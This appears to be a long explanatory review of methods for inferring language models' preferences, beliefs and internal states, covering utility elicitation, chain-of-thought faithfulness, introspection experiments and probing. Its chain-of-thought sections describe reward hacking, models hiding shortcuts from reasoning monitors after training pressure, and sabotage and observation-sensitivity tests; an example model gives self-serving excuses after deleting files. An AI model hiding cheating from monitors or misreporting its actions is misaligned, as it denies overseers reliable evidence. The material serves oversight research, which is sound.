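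The order of the options affected the choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting other choices.

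This is evidence that averaging removes something unrelated to the outcomes. A 50–50 split doesn't establish indifference, because a model with a weak preference and a stronger habit of answering "A" would produce the same split. The two explanations give the model different rewards and planners but predict the same answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested other changes to the prompt in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. However, none of the changes gave the model a different task, and people mostly use models for tasks.

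In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) embedded the same kind of choice in writing tasks. The model had to choose between two outcomes, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task at all. They tested five models and collected over 1.2 million choices, some between countries and others between outcomes from a set of 50 similar to those used by Mazeika and colleagues.

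The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. Exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification was compared with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked higher for six regions in the school essay, two in the video script, and none in the other three contexts.

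The task a model was doing affected its choices more than the wording of the question did. In choices between countries, the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent. Critics therefore have a stronger case if they point to the task than if they point only to wording and order. Running the test with no task doesn't avoid the problem, because Trhlik and colleagues found that this condition produced distinctive choices and was often an outlier.

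These shifts may occur because the model values different things in different tasks, or because it values the same things throughout and adjusts its answer to what it expects the reader of a school essay to want. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations. The finding that nuclear war ranks near the bottom in every context holds under either explanation, but anyone claiming that a model values one life as much as some number of others needs to specify the context.

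### Whether a model works for what it prefers

If a model wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Then they gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the offer.

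The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. But the models could do better, since work from a prompt that stressed the importance of performing well won 76.8 per cent of the time against work from a prompt that did not.

A model might want an outcome and still ignore the offer because it doesn't believe the sponsor exists. This is less likely because the models wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of the time against a version with no sponsor. The offer therefore had some effect, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid. A trained aversion to harmful requests could explain the worse writing even if the models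 didn't believe in the sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. Their experiments cover writing quality, but other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

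*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' answers to direct questions about their preferences predict their choices in games. It uses only the final round of each game, so two uncertain parts of the planner, how far ahead the model plans and how much it discounts the future, can't affect its choice. The predictions still failed, most consistently about how much money the model would end up with. Either the preferences or some other part of the planner must differ between the questions and the games.

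### Identical answers from different processes

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no conversation, however long and sensible, could guarantee that a machine is intelligent. Grzankowski (2024) retells the argument in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. In a conversation of any fixed length, there is a finite number of sensible things to say at each point. Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored all of these conversations in a table. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line. It could discuss any topic just by looking up its replies. The planner that always picks tea works in the same way, with a table of one line.

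Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table. If a person could type any of 1,000 things at each of ten turns, the table would need 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he wanted to show that being intelligent is not the same as producing intelligent answers. Good answers can still be evidence of intelligence if we have reason to think they didn't come from anything like this table.

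Grzankowski doubts that we have enough reason to infer from a language model's answers that it uses a process similar to ours. He criticizes a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research and called the model an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. When a child passes a psychological test, we already know that her brain resembles the brains of adults who pass it, so a similar process is the best explanation. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, which is built very differently and was trained on a vast amount of internet text.

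One could reply that GPT-4 handled new combinations of tasks, which a fixed table could not do. Grzankowski grants that language models are flexible, but thinks that flexibility is not enough for understanding. He uses an example by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to send replies, without ever connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Grzankowski holds that a system understands only if it processes signals because of what they mean, and that researchers have to look inside the system to find out whether it does.

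Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how examining an agent's algorithm could help infer its preferences. Alice calls a bet in poker against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. In one version, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half. She calls in both versions, but the algorithm reveals what she wants. However, this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and the numbers in a language model aren't labelled.

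### Believing a claim or accepting it for a purpose

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that examining a model's internals is not enough either, because some mental states differ mainly in how they affect behaviour from one situation to another. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence and still not believe it at home.

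Suppose the model that tidies the project folder deletes files as though each one had a backup. It might believe the backups exist, or it might accept this without believing it because the job goes faster that way. In either case, the claim would affect what the model does and fit with the other claims it relies on. Friedman and Duede therefore expect acceptance to meet many of the requirements for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein set out, and they think current probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief.

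According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A test should therefore change the evidence and the stakes separately:

| Change | If the model believes the files have backups | If it only accepts this for the tidying job |
|---|---|---|
| A log shows that last night's backup failed | It stops relying on the backups | It may carry on, because the job still goes faster |
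| The evidence stays the same, but a lost file would cost much more | It still treats the backups as real | It may stop relying on them |
| The evidence stays the same, but the task is now to list unprotected files for an insurer | It lists none | It may list many |

The change in stakes has to be chosen carefully, because most beliefs are less than certain. Suppose the model thinks there is a 0.95 probability that a file has a backup, and deleting the file saves one minute of work. The expected gain is 0.95 minutes. If deleting a file without a backup loses L minutes, the expected loss is 0.05 × L minutes, so deleting is worthwhile only while L is below 19. So even a model that believes the backups exist would stop deleting once the stakes were high enough.

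If one stable probability guides the model, the limit should be about 19 times the gain in every task with the same evidence, whereas the limit should change with the task if the model accepts the claim only for tidying. This calculation assumes that the model weighs expected gains against expected losses, which is an assumption about its planner. Varying the context rules out many more explanations than a single choice does, but it still requires an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

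Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s, shows what varied tests can achieve. Investigators questioned him with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answers. He succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer, so he must have been picking up cues. Grzankowski concedes that the investigators needed only more behaviour to solve the case. Block's table could pass even these tests if it were large enough, but Friedman and Duede mainly want to predict and steer real systems, and no real system contains such a table.

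Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Watching the model delete one file does not severely test whether it believes in the backups, because it would also delete the file if it merely accepted that they existed. The test would be much closer to severe if the model refused to delete files after the backup failed and kept to the same limit across several unrelated tasks. They accept that such results may not hold in untested contexts, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

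## Inferring states from what a model says about itself

An employee could try to find out whether the tidying model believed in the backups by asking it. If it answers "I believed the file had a backup", that answer is evidence of a belief only under a bridging assumption with two parts:

- The state caused the report. The model gave this answer because it had believed in the backup.
- The report would have differed if the state had differed. Without the belief, the model would have given another answer.

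An excuse can satisfy the first part and fail the second. Suppose the model believed there was a backup and gave its answer for that reason, but would have given the same answer to avoid blame if it had known there was none. The answer is true, but it doesn't help the employee tell whether the model believed there was a backup or knew there wasn't.

The answer may also come from the transcript. If a log in the conversation contains the line "backup complete", the model can reread that line and infer what it probably believed. Anyone else with the log could make the same inference, so the employee would learn nothing from the answer that they couldn't learn from the log.

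Some older programs were designed so that their reports about themselves depended on their internal states. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, worked through explicit rules and could display the rule it had just applied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has no such list of rules to display. Researchers therefore have to test whether its reports depend on its states.

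Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. They also answer questions about themselves afterwards. The written reasoning can affect an action because the model processes it along with the rest of the text, but a later answer cannot have affected the action it describes.

### Reasoning written before an answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it includes whatever led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning is faithful in their 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model picked the hinted answer only when the hint was there, the hint had probably changed its choice, and faithful reasoning should have included it.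 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 out of 200 answers, and mentions it in 25 of those and in none of the other 100. Of the 175 answers without a mention, 75 (43 per cent) still depend on the hint. Finding no mention lowers the probability that the model used the hint only from 50 to 43 per cent, while finding one raises it to 100.

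Further training helped only a little. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers alone, mentions became more common at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful. For *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4o to check another model's programming work for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They found that the reasoning often contained a plan to subvert the task, and that a monitor with access to the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

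The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may have to work out in writing how to cheat on a long programming job. It is easier to change what a model tends to write than what it must write to do the task. If this explanation is right, missing reasoning is more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### When training reaches the written reasoning

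Developers might try to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose a model earns 1 point each time its program passes some tests and loses 0.7 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The program always passes with a shortcut but only 40 per cent of the time without one.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
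| Works without the shortcut | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work gets a higher reward than a shortcut the model mentions, but a shortcut it doesn't mention gets the highest reward. Training reinforces behaviour that gets a higher reward, so if the model ever happens to take the shortcut without mentioning it, training will favour doing so again. The model doesn't need to plan to hide anything for this to happen. The penalty changes what the model writes but not what it does, which violates the second part of the bridging assumption.

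Something similar happened in a training run at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by accident (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

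Someone who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. Google also found that mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. This is only one comparison, but it fits the arithmetic in the table. Google cited the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

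The reasoning was still some evidence of hacking after the training, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. But a monitor's error rate measured before the training would have been badly out of date. Researchers who found that the reasoning revealed 89 per cent of hacks would have to check again after each round of training.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents with other models. A technical error let the reward depend on the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time.

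Readers disagreed about whether the error had any effect. One argued that it was confined to computer use, office work and some science and engineering tasks, where the reward depends on finishing the task and the reasoning is irrelevant. Another replied that a model grading the work could easily mark it down for a stated intention to cheat. A third pointed out that Claude Opus 4.8 had much less of its reasoning exposed than Opus 4.7, but was not significantly more or less stealthy in a test of covert sabotage. This is some evidence that the exposure did little. But developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, so Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits from earlier models.

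The link can weaken even when the reward never depends on the reasoning. In the post, one co-author suspects that ordinary training on final answers weakens it more than the accidents do, because the model doesn't sharply distinguish its reasoning from its output. If training discourages an admission in the answer, the admission may disappear from the reasoning too.

Developers can at least test whether the reward depends directly on the model's reasoning. They can take a finished training episode, change only the reasoning and compute the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, training has been acting directly on the reasoning they hoped to use as evidence of the model's states. Outside researchers usually can't run this test and have to rely on what the developer reports.

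### Privileged access

The privileged access hypothesis holds that a language model can report on its internal states much as a person can report a headache, without first studying its own behaviour. As Barez and colleagues define it, a model that is asked in the right way can access internal variables and intermediate computations that outsiders can't reliably work out from its behaviour. This would give it an advantage in interpreting itself.

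A model's answers about its own states support the hypothesis that it can introspect only if they are more accurate than those of another model with the same information. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the model may be drawing on general information about language models or inferring its states from the transcript.

Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. But in an experiment reported by Barez and colleagues, models were no better at judging their own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token) than that of other models. Their apparent self-knowledge may therefore have come from general reasoning. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

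### Injecting a concept

In his 2025 paper "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models", Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for privileged access by putting a state into a model and asking whether it noticed. He first found a direction for a concept, such as bread, by recording the model's activations for that word and subtracting its average activations for many other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

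With this design, the experimenter knows what the state is because he created it, and the model can't discover the injection by rereading the conversation because nothing in the text reveals it. Lindsey required the model to detect the injection before it had written anything about the concept. Otherwise, it might have inferred the injection from its own writing about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is far below the detection rate. The model usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent.

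Adding a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any answer, so naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than noticing that something was injected. The injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and injections did not make the model answer "yes".

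Later experiments suggest that the ability is real but narrow. In "Feeling the Strength but Not the Source" (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues reproduced the 20 per cent figure with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Its performance fell sharply when they reworded the yes-no question or asked it to pick the injected concept from a list. A report that depends this much on wording is hard to interpret as a reading of an internal state. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was. It chose the right level out of four up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

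Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with larger open models in 2026. They found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably say what it was. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. That would mean the models have only limited access to their own thoughts.

A more fundamental criticism is that an injected direction is unlike an ordinary belief. A sudden "bread" activation is unusual in a conversation about something else, so a general sensitivity to unusual activations may be enough to detect it. A belief that the files have backups would not be unusual in that way. Even if the same ability extended to beliefs, we would have little reason to trust a model that misses four injections out of five when it reports that nothing is there.

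### Rating a state on a scale

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states with a number instead of describing them. They ask how confident a model is, for example, and Anthropic's welfare assessments have asked models to rate their own sentiment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probe readings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was, then recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each model.

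After every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation, so that later turns never contained the question. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gives 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has a rating of 7.5.

Over the ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe readings fell, although the two should have moved together if they measured the same state. Within turns, the link between them was weak unless the researchers took the probe reading after asking the question. In cases with a significant positive link, readings taken before the question explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6 per cent for readings taken after it.

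The rating question also shifted the readings. Martorell and Bianchi measured the same point in the model's reply after a rating question and after the user's ordinary next message, and the two readings typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations. Readings from one turn to the next normally had a correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.12 when a rating question came in between.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a model about a state changes that state, but their control allows another interpretation. A question about the length of the previous reply, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted the probe readings just as much. Both questions asked for a number, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to output a digit, with no change in anything like a mood. On either interpretation, the model's rating is a poor guide to what the probes measured before the question.

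When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. This result supports the first part of the bridging assumption, that the state contributes to the report.

But other states also contribute to the ratings. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating tracked the probe for interest much more closely than the probe for happiness. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's feelings instead of the model's. A low happiness rating may therefore reflect a general impression of a gloomy conversation. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, though the study included none as large as the leading commercial models.

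All of this assumes that the probes measure the right thing. Martorell and Bianchi built them from the replies of models told to act, for example, happy or sad, bored or interested. They confirmed that telling a model to reply in the happiest way possible raised its happiness reading, and that pushing activations along a probe's direction made the replies seem happier to another model. But these checks concern the mood a model expresses. If a model has some state that differs from what it expresses, the probes could miss it while the rating reflects it. The study shows that the two measures disagree, but using that as evidence against the ratings requires trusting the probes more.

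### Asking about an earlier choice

A user asks a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". The model seems to have had 7 in mind all along.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains how to test this. The tester plays the game many times with the same messages, has the program pick the most likely token at every step up to the final question, and allows random draws only in the final answer. The text and activations before that question are then identical in every game. If the model answers 7 in some games and 3 in others, the difference must have arisen while it was answering, because it can't have chosen different numbers earlier.

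The model could still have chosen the same number in every game. But if it answers 7 in 60 games out of 100 and gives other numbers in the rest, at least 40 of its answers don't report that choice.

Even if the model answered 7 every time, that wouldn't show it had chosen 7 before the final question. The question adds tokens, which give the model new activations before it answers, and 7 may be the number it favours when asked. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. The same mistake is possible with reasons, because a model asked why it chose 7 can make up a plausible reason on the spot, now that its answer is part of the text.

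Shkolnikov uses this argument to criticise a study by Luo and colleagues, who played a similar game and asked for the secret at different points in copies of the conversation. The answers drifted, and Luo and colleagues interpreted this as a change in what the model believed. But the longer conversation could equally have led to a different answer, with no earlier belief to change. Shkolnikov doesn't deny that models can represent such things before anyone asks, but holds that the evidence has to come from inside the model and not only from later answers.

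The employee who asks about the backups faces the same problem, because by the time she asks, the conversation may contain her complaint and the news that the file is gone for good. She could copy the conversation up to the deletion, continue one copy with an angry complaint and the other with a casual remark, then ask the same question in both. The model's state at the deletion is identical in the two copies. If the model answers in one copy that it believed a backup existed and in the other that it didn't, at least one answer is wrong about the earlier state.

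A single answer may also be an unlikely one that happened to be sampled. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to admitting that it deleted the file and 0.1 to denying it, about one conversation in ten will contain a denial. Shkolnikov therefore recommends comparing the scores for the possible answers before the program picks one. Even if the false answer scored higher, that would not establish deception, because it might score higher for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone.

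Researchers can sometimes track such a preference without asking a later question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, problems such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. It had to write several lines before its verdict. At each token they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with a "yes" verdict at that point, and P(no) is the same for "no". They counted the model as committed from the first point at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, provided it never switched sides afterwards. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 per cent of the probability shared between the two answers.

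Letting the model finish from each point would not have shown whether it had already settled on a verdict. Without random sampling, it would always write the same remaining text and reach the same verdict, even from the first token.

On average, the model committed to an answer between 17 and 31 tokens before the answer became visible, depending on the version of the task, so it wrote some of its reasoning after its preference had settled. The measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On a harder task, it showed the model settling on the wrong answer in eight cases, well before the answer appeared.

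Zhang and colleagues could calculate δ because the question came at the beginning, so "yes" and "no" had a meaning at every later token. To calculate it for the backups, someone would have to ask the tidying model about them before it started work, and that question might well lead it to check.

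## Reading activations with a trained classifier

Asking the tidying model about the backups may change what it does or only produce a convenient answer. A researcher with the weights can instead save the activations the model computed while it worked and give them to a probe, a classifier she trained on cases where she already knew the answer. Barez and colleagues describe how this method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to recover properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length from a network's layers. More recently, many researchers have trained probes to detect truth.

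### Training a linear probe

To train a linear probe for truth, the researcher does the following:

1. She collects statements and labels them 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false. "The city of Bhopal is in India" gets a 1 and "The giant anteater is a fish" gets a 0.
2. She runs the model on each statement and saves one activation, usually from the last word or the full stop, because that token's activation can carry information from the whole sentence.
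3. She sets some of the statements aside, often a fifth.
4. She fits the probe to the other statements by logistic regression.
5. She counts how many of the statements she set aside the probe labels correctly.

The formula is the one used in contrast-consistent search, p = σ(θ · a + b), but logistic regression fits θ and b to the labels. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and training has produced θ = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. For a new statement with the activation a = (2, 1), we get:

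θ · a + b = 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

The probe gives the statement an 82 per cent chance of being true, so it labels the statement true. During training, a statement with this activation would add a penalty of −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if its label was 1, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if its label was 0. Logistic regression fits θ and b by minimising the average penalty.

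The researcher needs the statements she set aside because a probe can fit its training examples without finding a pattern that holds for other statements. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. With fewer than 4,096 training statements, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if someone chose them by tossing a coin. But a probe trained on coin-toss labels would correctly classify only about half of the statements she set aside.

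High accuracy on held-out statements shows that the label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. To conclude that the model represents the statements as true or false, the researcher has to assume three more things:

- The labels track the state she is interested in, and not something that merely accompanies it in her examples.
- The model encodes that state along a direction.
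- The direction keeps its meaning in contexts that she didn't train on.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can therefore be accurate even if the model does not use what the probe detects.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode properties along directions. Much of its appeal comes from a 2013 discovery by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues about word vectors, the lists of numbers a program learns for words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you get a vector close to the one for "queen".

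A language model may develop a direction for truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so information about truth helps to predict what comes next. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this explanation from Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, who showed in artificial settings that this pattern can be enough to produce a linear representation of truth.

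The hypothesis could be false for some properties. A model could encode a property by making exactly one of two numbers positive. The activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would then have the property, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would lack it. No straight line separates the first two points from the last two, so a linear probe would fail even though the activations encode the property.

Even when a model encodes truth along a direction, logistic regression may find a different one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows how this happens when another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. In the invented example below, a true statement moves the activation one step along (1, 0), and a false statement moves it one step the other way. A statement about cities also moves it three steps along (1, 1), and a statement about animals moves it three steps back.

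| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| False, about a city | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| True, about an animal | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| False, about an animal | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates true statements from false ones perfectly because it cancels out the topic. Truth is encoded along (1, 0), but that direction classifies badly here because a false statement about a city scores higher than a true one about an animal. The most accurate probe therefore doesn't always show how the model encodes a property.

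Marks and Tegmark suggest subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which in this example gives (2, 0), the right direction. The researcher with the missing file found her direction d in the same way. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, probes built this way were about as accurate as logistic regression, and changing activations along their directions usually affected the models' answers more than changing them along the directions logistic regression found.

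### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans in much the same way, for example to tell from the activity in some region what kind of picture a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) say in *Decoding the Brain* that much of this work relies on an inference they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if someone can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

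Ritchie and colleagues argue that decodability is a poor guide to what a brain represents. A classifier can exploit any regularity that the scanner records, whether or not the rest of the brain responds to it. Similarly, someone outside a cinema could work out which film is showing from the light that leaks under the door, but the audience doesn't use that light to follow the film.

Decoding can also mislead about how a system represents information. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This works because each decimal number has exactly one binary equivalent (5 is always 101), so decoding binary digits from a system doesn't show that it represents numbers in binary.

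The same problem is acute for language models, because their activations carry a lot of information about the words in the text. Whether "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true depends only on its words and the facts. A powerful probe with enough examples could learn those facts itself and use them to classify the sentence, even if the model had never distinguished true from false. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on random labels or by applying it to an untrained network.

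### Training the probe on random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition every time it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags from English text, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

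| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

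Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because the probe can identify the word more easily there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its prompt-based method reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the study suggested otherwise. The random tag depends only on which word it is, and the activations encode that, so a high control score may reflect what is in the activations as well as the power of the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*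 (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that would convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. This message is shorter when the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations than when the probe has to memorise them.

Recent studies of language models often shuffle the real labels instead. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for a parity task (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97 per cent accurate on real labels and within 0.2 points of 50 per cent on shuffled ones. Such a result rules out memorisation, but not a correlation in the data. If all the lies in a collection were longer than the honest answers, a probe for length would score 100 per cent on the real labels and about 50 per cent on shuffled ones.

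To test whether a probe relies only on a particular property of the examples, researchers can train a second probe on labels shuffled among examples that share that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The study therefore also trained probes on labels shuffled within each position. It measured the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average, the real probes scored higher than the shuffled ones by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detected more than position. The researcher with the missing file could shuffle "lie" and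 "honest" labels among answers of the same length, but only if she has already thought of length as a possible explanation.

### Running the same analysis on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for studies of neural networks, in which researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis.

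One of its experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran BERT on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and trained linear probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from the random copies on any layer, although later layers showed an upward trend.

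The test counts how many of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one. If k of 100 do, then

p-value = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if k is at most 4. If 10 random networks matched the trained one, the p-value would be 11/101, or about 0.11.

A random network can do well at this because it still receives the words. It gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different lists of numbers, and some of that difference remains after the random layers. The probe then learns which patterns go with which words. BERT's activations contain information about sentiment, but this experiment gives no evidence that training put it there. The trained model would have to do better than the random ones to support a claim that it computes the sentiment of a review.

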